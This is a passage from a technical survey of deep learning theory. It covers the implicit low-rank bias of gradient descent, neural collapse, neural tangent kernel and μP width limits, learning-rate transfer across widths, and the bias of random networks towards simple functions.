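| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimising the nuclear norm would give x = 0, and minimising any other norm would also keep x within a bounded range. Gradient flow can instead make x grow without limit. With two or more layers, a positive singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never reaches it, so the determinant of the network's matrix can't change sign. If the determinant starts positive, the product of x and the entry that should be 0 must exceed the product of the other two entries. Training drives those two towards 1 and the entry that should be 0 towards its target, so x must keep growing. When the entry that should be 0 has fallen to 0.01, for example, x must be about 100 or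 more. Razin and Cohen proved that this happens with probability at least one half over random initial weights, at every depth of two or more, if training drives the loss to zero. Every norm then goes to infinity while the effective rank falls towards 1.

This rules out norms as a general explanation, but it doesn't strictly contradict the conjecture, which assumes that training converges to a finite matrix. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that meets this condition. In one version, the smallest nuclear norm of any perfect fit is 400, but training from tiny weights ends at a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

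Li and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the conjecture. They show that, under some assumptions, a two-layer factorisation trained from infinitesimal weights follows the same path as a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. The procedure first finds a stationary point among rank-1 matrices. If this doesn't minimise the loss, it adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and trains again with rank 2 allowed, then repeats with higher ranks as needed. Gradient flow behaves this way because, near each stationary point, components in all the unused directions grow exponentially, and the fastest-growing one soon becomes much larger than the rest. The procedure is a heuristic, so it can end at a higher rank than is needed to fit the data.

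The equivalence requires very small initial weights, particularly with two layers. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, shrinking the initial weights changed the results of two-layer networks but made no visible difference with three layers. Li and colleagues prove that initial size matters much less with three or more layers, although their proof for these deeper networks covers only the early part of training. Greedy learning is therefore more plausible at practical settings in deep networks than in two-layer networks, where the theory is most complete.

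### ReLU networks: a counterexample and a conditional guarantee

In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues write that analyses of deep linear networks consistently show greedy learning, one component at a time. They list depth, small initial weights, weight decay and noise from small batches among the factors that strengthen this effect. Nonlinear networks often learn in stages too, but the nonlinear models that theorists have solved each isolate one mechanism, and Simon and colleagues report that no common framework has emerged. We therefore can't assume that a result about staged learning in one architecture holds in another.

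Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, show that even a very small ReLU network can lack the low-rank bias of its linear counterpart. Their network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and is trained with the squared loss on two examples. The examples' inputs are unit vectors strictly between 90° and 180° apart, and their target outputs are unit vectors that aren't multiples of each other. A network with a rank-1 first layer can always fit these examples perfectly. Yet if the initial weights are small enough and gradient flow reaches zero loss, the first layer always has rank 2.

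In a rank-1 first layer, the weight vectors of the two hidden units lie on one line. If they point the same way, the units' responses are proportional and can't produce two independent outputs. The vectors must therefore point in exactly opposite directions, with each unit responding to a different input. But when a ReLU unit responds to only one input, training moves its weight vector only along that input. Since the inputs are less than 180° apart, weight vectors that start small also end up less than 180° apart.

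The trained first layer can also end far from rank 1. Another of the theorems covers inputs 120° apart and a second layer that starts at zero. With probability at least 2/9, the weight vectors then end between 60° and 150° apart, with lengths between 0.87 and 1.42. In 288 simulated runs with inputs about 91° apart, 79 reached negligible loss, and all 79 had a first layer clearly of rank 2. These results refute the claim that gradient descent lowers rank in every ReLU network. They provide little evidence about large networks, because they involve only two training examples and a choice between rank 1 and rank 2, though Timor and colleagues say the proof extends to wider networks trained on two examples.

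Their result for deep ReLU networks does point toward low rank, but it concerns the fit with the smallest weights, not the fit that training finds. It uses the ratio of each layer's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This ratio is 1 for a rank-1 matrix and 1/√r for a matrix with *r* equal singular values. If a network with k layers fits the data and no layer has a Frobenius norm above B, then in the smallest-norm fit by a deeper network with k′ layers, the average ratio is at least (1/B)^{k/k′}. The theorem assumes fully connected layers, a single positive output, and at least one input of length 1 or less with a desired output of 1 or more.

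For example, if a three-layer network fits the data with B = 10, the average ratio is at least 0.50 at 10 layers, 0.79 at 30 and 0.93 at 100. This is because the layers must together turn an input of length at most 1 into an output of at least 1, so their largest singular values must average at least 1. In a very deep network with the smallest total norm that allows this, the other singular values must be small on average.

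For classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the same reasoning gives a bound that approaches 0.71 as depth increases, which corresponds to about two equal singular values per layer. The bound applies only if training reaches the best possible margin, and Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only a stationary point. For the squared loss, Timor and colleagues cite a proof by Boursier and colleagues (2022) that gradient flow finds the smallest-norm fit in two-layer ReLU networks, but the proof requires orthogonal training inputs and certain initial weights. Timor and colleagues know of no such guarantee for ReLU networks in general, although weight decay pushes training toward small-norm fits. The argument also fails for networks with residual connections, which carry the signal past a layer, so the layer no longer needs a large singular value to pass it on. The deep result is therefore best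 read as a reason to look for low rank in large networks, but it can't be used to predict how low the rank will be.

### Neural collapse and the depth of the classifier

Image classifiers are a more practical test, because their last layers often settle into a known arrangement. This is called neural collapse, which *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) credits to 2020 work by Papyan and colleagues. A network trained well past zero training error gives all images of one class nearly the same features. The class averages, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible, and the final weights line up with them. The averages form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, any two averages are about 96° apart. The arrangement has rank K − 1 for K classes, so its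 rank is 9 for ten classes.

Garrod and colleagues replace everything before the last few layers of a network with freely adjustable features, leaving a deep linear "head" of L layers on top of them. They train this model with cross-entropy and no weight decay, so any bias must come from depth, initialisation and gradient descent. With one layer in the head, neural collapse gives the largest margin for a fixed total weight size. With two layers and at least six classes, or three or more layers and at least four classes, neural collapse is only a local optimum, and some lower-rank arrangement gives a larger margin.

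Low-rank matrices lose less of their norm when multiplied together. If every matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and *r* equal singular values, the class scores produced by the features and an L-layer head have norm r^{−L/2}. Ten classes spaced evenly around a circle give rank 2. Neighbouring classes are only 36° apart, and for scores of equal norm the margin is about 12 times smaller than under neural collapse. But the norm of the scores is larger by a factor of (9/2)^{L/2}, which is about 9.5 with three layers and 20 with four, so the circle has the larger margin from four layers on. Garrod and colleagues prove that the circle is optimal in the limit of infinite depth, among a restricted set of symmetric arrangements.

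The larger scores lower the loss by making predictions more confident, but crowding the classes together makes them harder to tell apart. A better margin relative to the weights can therefore come with worse predictions.

The solution also depends on the path training takes. For specially structured initial weights, singular values in this model grow at a rate set by the same power of their size that Arora and colleagues derived. If the head has two or more layers, the larger singular values grow faster while all of them are small. Width weakens this effect because in a very wide network with random weights, the relevant singular values initially grow at almost the same speed. Depth then has little difference to amplify, and training can still end in neural collapse. This may explain why neural collapse is so common in practice even though depth makes it suboptimal.

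Garrod and colleagues then trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a fully connected ReLU head of varying depth and width. They measured the effective rank of the matrix of average class scores, with five runs for each setting. With a one-layer head, the rank was about 9, as neural collapse requires. It fell as the head got deeper, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose as the head got wider. Because they varied depth and width directly, their results are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than finding low rank in trained networks would be. However, they tested only ten-class problems, and the head, whose depth they varied, had no residual connections.

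Among 45 of the MNIST models, those with lower effective rank were generally less accurate on new images, though Garrod and colleagues note exceptions and call the relationship "not absolute". The correlation doesn't show that low rank itself caused the errors, because the models also differed in depth and width, which can affect generalisation in other ways. Peleg and Hein, for instance, found that extra depth worsened generalisation even in networks whose weights they had drawn at random.

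It does agree with what the margin calculation suggests, and it is the opposite of what happened in matrix completion, where low rank helped because the hidden matrix had low rank. Ten equally distinct classes need nine dimensions, and a bias towards fewer pushes them closer together. Whether a bias towards low rank helps therefore depends on the problem, and finding that a large network has low rank isn't enough to show that it generalises well.

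### Why language models cannot fully collapse

A language model usually chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while the features that feed its last layer typically have a few thousand dimensions. Neural collapse needs at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so it can't occur exactly in such a model. Garrod and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2023) on the "softmax codes" that replace it when there are too few dimensions. These codes spread the classes to get the largest margin the dimensions allow. The circle of ten classes is the two-dimensional case. In the ResNet experiments, depth lowered the rank even though the features had enough dimensions for neural collapse. In a language model, the rank is limited at any depth because the features have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

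A second obstacle is that different words can follow the same context. Neural collapse requires all examples of a class to share the same features. If both "mat" and "sofa" can follow a context, that context belongs to two classes, and its features can't match both classes' averages. Contexts that "mat" follows with probability 0.75 and 0.99 also need different features for the model to give the right probabilities. Complete collapse would erase this difference, so a model that predicts text well can't collapse completely.

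The theory also assumes that classes are equally common and that training continues far past a perfect fit. Words differ enormously in frequency, and one-pass training never reaches a perfect fit. A test on language models can therefore look only for partial versions of the pattern, for example by checking whether contexts with the same likely next word have more similar features in larger models. A positive result would show the same tendency as in image classifiers, but not that depth caused it. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, and in Garrod and colleagues' experiments, increasing width and increasing depth changed the rank in opposite directions.

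## Infinitely wide networks and how well they describe finite ones

A network can become easier to analyse as it gets wider. Each unit starts with random weights, and sums over many random units vary little from one draw to the next, just as the share of heads settles near one half over many coin tosses. Theorists have used this to describe how deep nonlinear networks train in two infinite-width limits. In the lazy limit, the hidden features barely change during training, while in the rich limit they change substantially. The theory of lazy training is more complete, but large networks depend on learning features, which only the rich limit describes.

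### Why weights move less in wider networks

Suppose a network has one input, one output and *n* linear hidden units. Unit *i* multiplies the input by wᵢ, the output layer multiplies the result by aᵢ, and the network's output is the sum of these products divided by √n. If the weights have random signs, dividing by √n keeps the initial output about the same size at every width. Let every wᵢ start at 1, half of the aᵢ at +1 and half at −1, so the output starts at zero. The only training example has input 1 and desired output 2.

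The output changes by only about 1/√n when a single weight changes by 1, so gradient flow also moves each weight at a rate proportional to 1/√n. But the 2n weights together move the output at a rate of about 2n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 2 per unit of error, whatever the width. The wider network therefore fits the example just as quickly with a smaller change to each weight.

This example has an exact solution. At width 4, half of the units' weights grow by 55% and the other half shrink by 36%. At width 100 all weights change by about 10%, and at width 10,000 by about 1%. The relative change shrinks as 1/√n. The percentages depend on the task, and a desired output of 4 would roughly double them in the wide networks.

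### The neural tangent kernel

If the weights change little during training, a linear approximation around their starting values describes the network well. The output is then its initial value plus, for each weight, the change in that weight times the output's initial sensitivity to it. This linearised network is linear in its weights but can still be highly nonlinear in its input.

Consider one small training step on an example x′. The step changes each weight in proportion to the error on x′ and to how sensitive the output at x′ is to that weight. The resulting change in the output at another input x is proportional to

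K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights θⱼ. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Simon and colleagues credit to 2018 work by Jacot and colleagues. It measures how strongly training on x′ affects the output at x.

In the example above, K(1, 1) is the average of aᵢ² + wᵢ² over the units. Training changes it from 2 to 2.04 at width 100 and from 2 to 2.0004 at width 10,000. With suitable scaling, the kernel of a nonlinear network is also an average over many units, so in a very wide network it barely depends on the random draw of the initial weights. At infinite width, it is the same for every draw and stays constant during training. The architecture and the distribution of the initial weights then determine the kernel, so one can calculate it before training.

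With the squared loss, the minimum-norm result for linear models applies in full to deep nonlinear networks, but only to those that stay close to their linearisation. Training such a network finds the perfect fit closest to the initial weights.

### Smooth patterns first

The kernel also determines the order of learning. Suppose there are two training inputs, and the kernel equals 2 for each input with itself and 1 for the pair. Under gradient flow, the errors r₁ and r₂ change at the rates −(2r₁ + r₂) and −(r₁ + 2r₂). Adding and subtracting these equations shows that the sum of the errors decays at rate 3 and their difference at rate 1. At time 1, about 5% of the sum remains, compared with 37% of the difference.

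If the two inputs are nearly alike, the kernel between them might be 1.9. The rates are then 3.9 and 0.1, so 2% of the sum and 90% of the difference remain at time 1. The network therefore learns what similar inputs have in common much faster than it learns how they differ.

With more inputs, the kernel's eigenvectors take the place of the sum and the difference. Each eigenvector is a pattern of error that keeps its shape as it shrinks. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) writes the loss of a lazy network as a sum over these patterns, where each term decays as exp(−2λt) and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are waves, and low-frequency waves generally have larger eigenvalues than high-frequency ones, so the network tends to learn smooth components first. This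 tendency is called spectral bias.

Spectral bias affects the final solution as well as the order in which the network learns patterns. To produce a pattern of size *c* with eigenvalue λ, a linearised network must move its weights by a squared distance of at least c²/λ. This minimum is 100 times as large for a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 as for an equally large pattern with eigenvalue 1. Since training finds the fit closest to the initial weights, it fills the gaps between training examples with smooth functions where it can.

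Vyas and colleagues derive the decay formula for training on a stream of fresh data. Unlike the maximum-margin and minimum-norm results, the formula doesn't require the network to reach a perfect fit, so it can apply to one-pass training. It is limited by its assumption that the kernel stays fixed.

### Where the fixed kernel fails

A lazy network can't adapt its features to the task. Suppose the correct output is the square of one unknown weighted sum of 1,000 inputs. A general quadratic function of 1,000 inputs has about 500,000 coefficients, and a kernel that treats all directions alike needs enough data to determine roughly all of those coefficients. A network that learns features can strengthen its weights along the one useful direction, so it needs much less data.

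Simon and colleagues report that predictions from linearised networks often overestimate how much data learning requires. They cite Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) and a 2022 paper by Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran on the limitations of the NTK. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise rejected the strict infinite-width limit as a model of deep networks, because networks in that limit don't learn representations, and proposed adding corrections for finite width.

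Whether a network is lazy, meaning that its weights hardly move as it learns, depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network of 200 ReLU units learned to imitate a network of three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the units' weights grew and turned toward those of the three target units. When it was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, yet the loss still fell. A large factor turns small weight changes into large output changes. Dividing the output of a wide network by only √n, where n is the width, has the same effect.

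The linear approximation may work better for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on a smaller dataset. Simon and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests fine-tuning is nearly linear, citing Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025). This is plausible because the kernel of a pretrained network reflects features the network has already learned, so keeping them fixed does less harm than it would in a network with random weights. If the approximation holds, one could calculate the kernel from the pretrained weights and use it to predict which parts of a new task the model will learn first. However, most of the bias would then come from pretraining, which a linear theory of fine-tuning does not explain.

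### The limit in which features are learned

Dividing the output by n instead of √n gives a different limit. In the small example, the weights must change much more to reach the same output. At every width, the weights end at 2.06 in half of the units and at 0.49 in the other half. The kernel grows from 2 to about 4.5 during training, so its initial value no longer determines what the network learns. To fit the example in the same time at every width, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, must grow in proportion to n.

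For deeper networks, Yang and Hu (2021) worked out how the initial weights and learning rates of all the layers must depend on width, a set of rules called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. According to Simon and colleagues, this analysis also showed that training is either lazy or rich under every way of scaling a network with width that neither blows up nor becomes trivial. Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, found that a rich limit approximates finite networks better than the NTK limit unless learning rates are very small, but concluded that both limits have considerable weaknesses.

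μP can differ very little from common practice. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, compares it with the standard parameterisation for networks whose hidden layers train by gradient descent. The only difference is the typical size of the initial output weights, which is 1/n under μP and 1/√n in the standard version. At width 10,000, that is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. With Adam, μP also divides the learning rate by n.

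### Learning rates that transfer

μP has a practical benefit, called hyperparameter transfer. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Under μP the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so developers can find it cheaply on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. When Yang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of several widths on a small text dataset, the best rate fell with width under the standard parameterisation and stayed nearly constant under μP. Hayou notes that they demonstrated transfer in language models of GPT-3 scale, but that other groups had mixed results.

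Hayou proved that under μP, the best learning rate for linear networks of any depth converges to a nonzero value as the width n grows. After one training step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate, with degree equal to the number of trained layers L. As width grows, every coefficient above the linear one vanishes, so the loss becomes a quadratic function of the learning rate. With a single training example whose squared input values average 1, the best rate tends to 1/L, and the difference from this limit shrinks as 1/√n. Another theorem covers any fixed number of steps.

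The same proof shows that transfer fails under the standard parameterisation, because a step at a fixed learning rate has a larger effect in a wider network, so the best rate falls to zero as width increases. Under the NTK parameterisation, the best rate grows without limit. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) attributes this to feature learning weakening as 1/√width, and a higher learning rate partly offsets that weakening.

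Convergence at infinite width doesn't guarantee that hyperparameters transfer well at the widths people use. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) estimates that the best setting shifts by an amount of order 1/width and is exactly the same only at infinite width. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, consider the extra loss from using a narrow network's best settings in an infinitely wide one. They call transfer fast if this extra loss shrinks faster with width than the loss gap between the two networks when each uses its own best settings. They prove that this is when tuning on a smaller network saves computation.

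The loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so a learning rate that is off by a small amount *b* raises the loss by only about b². If the loss gap and *b* both shrink in inverse proportion to the network's width, making the network ten times as wide cuts the gap by a factor of ten and the extra loss from transferring the learning rate by a factor of a hundred. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an explicit penalty on the weights transfers at least this well in a model with fixed random features.

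But μP doesn't ensure fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to decide whether a random point in 64 dimensions lies farther from the centre than the median distance. The best learning rate kept drifting as width grew, and the extra loss from transfer shrank no faster than the loss gap. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) gives a linear example in which the best rate converges at the usual speed but transfer is still not fast. An infinitely wide network can solve that task perfectly in one step, so the loss gap vanishes unusually quickly.

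### Why a shared learning rate does not mean a shared function

Ghosh and colleagues next asked why transfer is usually fast in practice. They used Adam to train four-layer Llama-type language models at widths from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate at width 128 was also essentially the best at larger widths, even though the wider networks were clearly better at predicting text. The part of the loss that extra width can remove fell with width n as n^(−0.52), so going from 128 to 2,048 would cut it to about a quarter.

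To explain this, Ghosh and colleagues split each weight update into directions and ranked them by how much they changed the loss. In each layer, the top 60 directions accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly identical at all widths. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training, but that contribution depended only weakly on the learning rate. So the top directions determine the best learning rate, while much of the wider network's advantage comes from the rest.

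When the best learning rate stays the same across widths, that is therefore only weak evidence that the networks learn the same function. The best rate depends mostly on the part of the function that networks of all widths learn alike, so it can stay the same while the rest changes. In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues found that the best rate was almost the same at every width for the easiest quarter of the held-out images, which the networks learned mainly through the top directions. For the hardest 5%, the best rate fell noticeably as width increased. Which images were hardest also varied more between networks than which were easiest.

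These results also depend on the optimiser. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced Adam with Muon, only about the top 10 directions contributed the same amount at every width, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 did clearly worse in wide networks than the best rate for those networks. Muon's updates are more even, so less of the improvement comes from a few shared directions. Ghosh and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative, and their widest language models were much narrower than GPT-3, which has widths up to 12,288.

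### Comparing the functions directly

Vyas and colleagues compared the predictions of networks of different widths on individual inputs to test whether the networks learned the same function. They used μP and mostly trained on fresh data, so that memorised examples wouldn't distort the comparison. Above a certain width, which depended on the task, the loss curves almost coincided.

| Task and network | Amount of training | Width for near agreement |
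|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, ResNet | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | Four passes with heavily varied images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, transformer | One pass through the text | About 4,000 |

The networks' scores for the correct answer on held-out inputs also approached those of the widest network, as did the similarities between the hidden features of different inputs and the attention patterns of the transformers. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a shared learning rate or even a shared loss curve, because two networks with equal loss can make different mistakes. It suggests that a bias measured in a moderately wide network also holds in a wider one if both use μP and train on the same data for the same time. Vyas and colleagues did not find this consistency in networks with the NTK parameterisation.

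On ImageNet and in language modelling, networks of different widths agreed less as training went on. The narrower networks fell behind first, and the wider ones continued to agree for longer. One cause is the random initial weights, which make each narrow network slightly different. Averaging the predictions of several networks removes this variation, but averages of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. The narrow networks therefore shared a systematic error, which was larger on harder tasks.

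Vyas and colleagues traced this error to the kernel. In small lazy networks, the kernel's eigenvalues were almost the same at every width, but its eigenvectors differed. In narrower networks, more of the correct function lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so the networks took longer to learn it. Kernels calculated from trained ResNets showed the same pattern. Spectral bias was therefore present at every width, but the parts of the task it delayed varied with width.

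The late differences also limit the use of simple corrections to the infinite-width theory. Perturbation theory around the rich limit predicts that the excess loss shrinks as 1/width on every task. Vyas and colleagues found power laws on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, but the exponents differed between the two tasks and were far from the predicted one. The loss still seemed to approach a limit as width grew.

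The disagreements were larger when the networks trained repeatedly on the same data. After many passes through 200,000 images, their training losses differed even at the largest widths, though their test losses still converged. After many passes through 50,000 images with half of the labels randomised, some averages of narrower networks did better on test images than averages of wider ones.

All these comparisons use the widest trained network as a stand-in for the infinite one. They are evidence that networks approach a common limit as they get wider, but nobody has calculated the function a transformer would learn at that limit. Researchers could still use a smaller network to predict a larger one without knowing a formula for either.

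### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Many theorists assume that practical networks are noisy, finite versions of an infinitely large model. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to solving a fluid-flow equation on a grid, where a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. A wider or deeper network would similarly approximate the infinite model more closely. They say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it, but that much of the theory of large networks relies on it.

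The hypothesis implies that finite size typically makes a network worse and is useful only because it saves data, time, memory or computation. Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Narrower networks did better on noisy labels, but this is a weak candidate for such a benefit. Vyas and colleagues suspect that such cases occur only when networks train on the same data more than once, and stopping earlier or penalising large weights might give wide networks the same advantage.

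A more basic difficulty is that a network may have more than one infinite version. In a residual network the layers' contributions add up, so a very deep network must scale each one down. With 100 layers, one can divide each contribution by 100 or by √100 = 10. Dividing by 100 keeps the total stable if the contributions all point the same way. Dividing by 10 keeps it stable if they point in independent random directions, because their sum then grows only as the square root of the number of layers. As more layers are added, the first scaling makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while the second makes it wander like a random walk.

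Both choices give well-defined limits, but Simon and colleagues, citing Dey and colleagues (2025), report that the two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic transformers. An inductive bias derived in one limit may therefore be wrong for a transformer that follows the other, however large the transformer is. It isn't clear yet which limit is more important.

The order in which width and depth are taken to infinity can also matter. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) distinguishes theories that make width infinite before depth from theories in which both grow at a fixed ratio. In networks without residual connections, this ratio affects the result. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) shows that the order makes no difference for linear residual networks, even during training. The error from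 finite depth is of order 1/√depth, so quadrupling the number of layers halves it.

If the training set stays fixed while the network grows without limit, the network can eventually fit all of it, and the theory no longer describes how real models' loss falls as they grow. Developers usually increase data and model size together, so Simon and colleagues think that theories of this practice probably need limits in which both grow at once. Vyas and colleagues caution that their findings apply only when training time is fixed as width increases.

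For a linear network with one trained layer, Sakai and Imaizumi proved that the best learning rate transfers fast if the number of training steps grows more slowly than √width. Quadrupling the width thus allows somewhat less than twice as many steps. In a transformer of fixed depth, quadrupling the width gives about 16 times as many weights, so training takes about 16 times as many steps if the data grow in proportion to the weights and each step uses the same number of examples. Developers can reduce the number of steps by using more examples in each, and the learning rate may transfer fast even when the theorem's condition isn't met. But the proof doesn't cover the way developers scale up language models.

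## Preference for simple functions: from Boolean networks to transformers

Spectral bias, a preference for smooth functions, was derived for networks whose kernel stays fixed. Some researchers claim more broadly that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, and that almost any method of finding weights that fit the data will therefore find a simple fit. In very small networks, one can test by counting whether most settings produce simple functions.

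### Counting functions

The parameter-function map matches each setting of a network's weights with the function the network computes. Many settings can produce the same function. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero, both are negative a quarter of the time, and the output is then always 0. Both are positive another quarter of the time, and the output is then 1 unless both inputs are 0. Four other functions each appear an eighth of the time. Two binary inputs allow 16 functions, so the unit computes "always 0" four times as often as it would if functions were chosen uniformly, and it never computes ten of them.

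That unit's bias comes partly from the functions it can't compute. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) avoided this complication by using a network that can compute almost every function of its inputs. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. In ten billion uniform random draws from these functions, the chance of drawing any function twice is about 10⁻¹⁹.

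Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and ranked the resulting functions by how often they appeared. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function with rank r has probability 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. The formula has no adjustable constants. The most common function therefore appears in about 1.1% of samples and the thousandth in about 0.001%. They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because ten billion samples can't measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

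### Measuring simplicity

Every function with a high probability was also simple, as measured by the Lempel-Ziv complexity of its 128 outputs written as a string of bits. Lempel-Ziv complexity is roughly the number of distinct chunks that a standard compression method must store, so it is much lower for a string of 128 zeros than for a string of 128 coin tosses. Valle Pérez and colleagues used it in place of Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of simplicity that no algorithm can compute in general. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that produces its outputs.

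They expected this from a result in algorithmic information theory, which limits the probability of a function f to at most

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. The limit falls exponentially as complexity rises. It doesn't prove that a bias exists, because a network that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. It also sets only a ceiling, so a simple function can still be rare.

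Other measures, such as the length of a function's shortest Boolean formula, also correlated with probability, but they don't always agree with each other. For example, a very short program can compute the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. But in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which lists the combinations of inputs that give a 1, parity needs 64 cases for seven inputs.

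Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, found that two-layer networks with discrete weights correspond one to one with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which makes DNF the natural measure of simplicity for these networks. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that random weights in this model exponentially favour functions with short formulas. The length of a function's shortest formula corresponds to the smallest weight norm that can produce it, so weight decay strengthens the bias. The model can learn functions with short formulas but not those that have only long ones. Mingard treats parity as a special case that generalises badly, although a short program can compute it. Simplicity in this model therefore depends on how easily the architecture can express a function,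 which may differ from how easily the function can be described.

### Activation, depth and weight scale

Teney and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, tested which components of a network cause the bias. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each on a grid of points, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by the frequencies of its component waves, the order of its component polynomials, and how well it compresses. The three measures correlated closely.

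| Component | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at any depth and weight scale |
| GELU and similar smooth functions | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh or sine | Rises sharply with depth and weight scale |
| More units per layer | No effect |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Residual connections | Among the lowest, at any depth |
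| Multiplying features together, as attention does | Higher, rising with depth and weight scale |

Transformers contain some components that favour simple functions and others that favour complex ones, so the table alone doesn't predict their bias. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changes to the architecture can raise it. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless on new data. A bias towards simplicity is therefore a property of popular architectures that neural networks in general don't share.

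The effect of depth also depends on how simplicity is measured. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves, for infinitely wide networks, that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards functions that output mostly zeros or mostly ones. Teney and colleagues saw almost no effect of depth on ReLU networks when they measured frequencies.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the bias toward simple functions by varying the scale of the initial weights in tanh networks. Small weights keep a tanh unit in the nearly straight part of its curve, while large ones make it jump between −1 and 1, and several layers of jumps produce jagged functions. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit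 the 64 training examples, and choosing uniformly among them does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Networks with initial weights eight times as large generalised much worse when the target function was simple, but networks at both scales did badly when it was very complex.

A moderate weakening of the bias matters this much because there are so many complex functions. About 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of each level grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions of 100 bits are together 65,536 times as likely as functions of 20 bits. In the networks with large weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were enough complex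 functions to outweigh this.

The same change had a similar effect on images. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger initial weights and more layers both worsened generalisation. This intervention is better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation between simplicity and accuracy. But larger initial weights can also make training lazier, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the architecture's bias from that of training.

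### Almost any search, or gradient descent?

If simple functions fill most of weight space, gradient descent may just be a faster way to find what a random search would eventually find. Under this view, called the volume hypothesis, the weights that fit the training data and generalise well occupy far more volume than those that fit it but generalise poorly.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated how often training their Boolean network found each function and compared this with an approximation of random sampling among functions that fit the data perfectly. The two agreed closely for Adam and for a variant of SGD, although plain SGD failed to fit the data at all. Mingard, Rees and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD found, using only how common functions of each complexity are in random networks and how well such functions fit the data. The predictions matched the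 main trends.

The counting approach also gives a guarantee for larger networks. If random weights fit all *m* training labels with probability P, then the expected error of a random perfect fit satisfies

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1),

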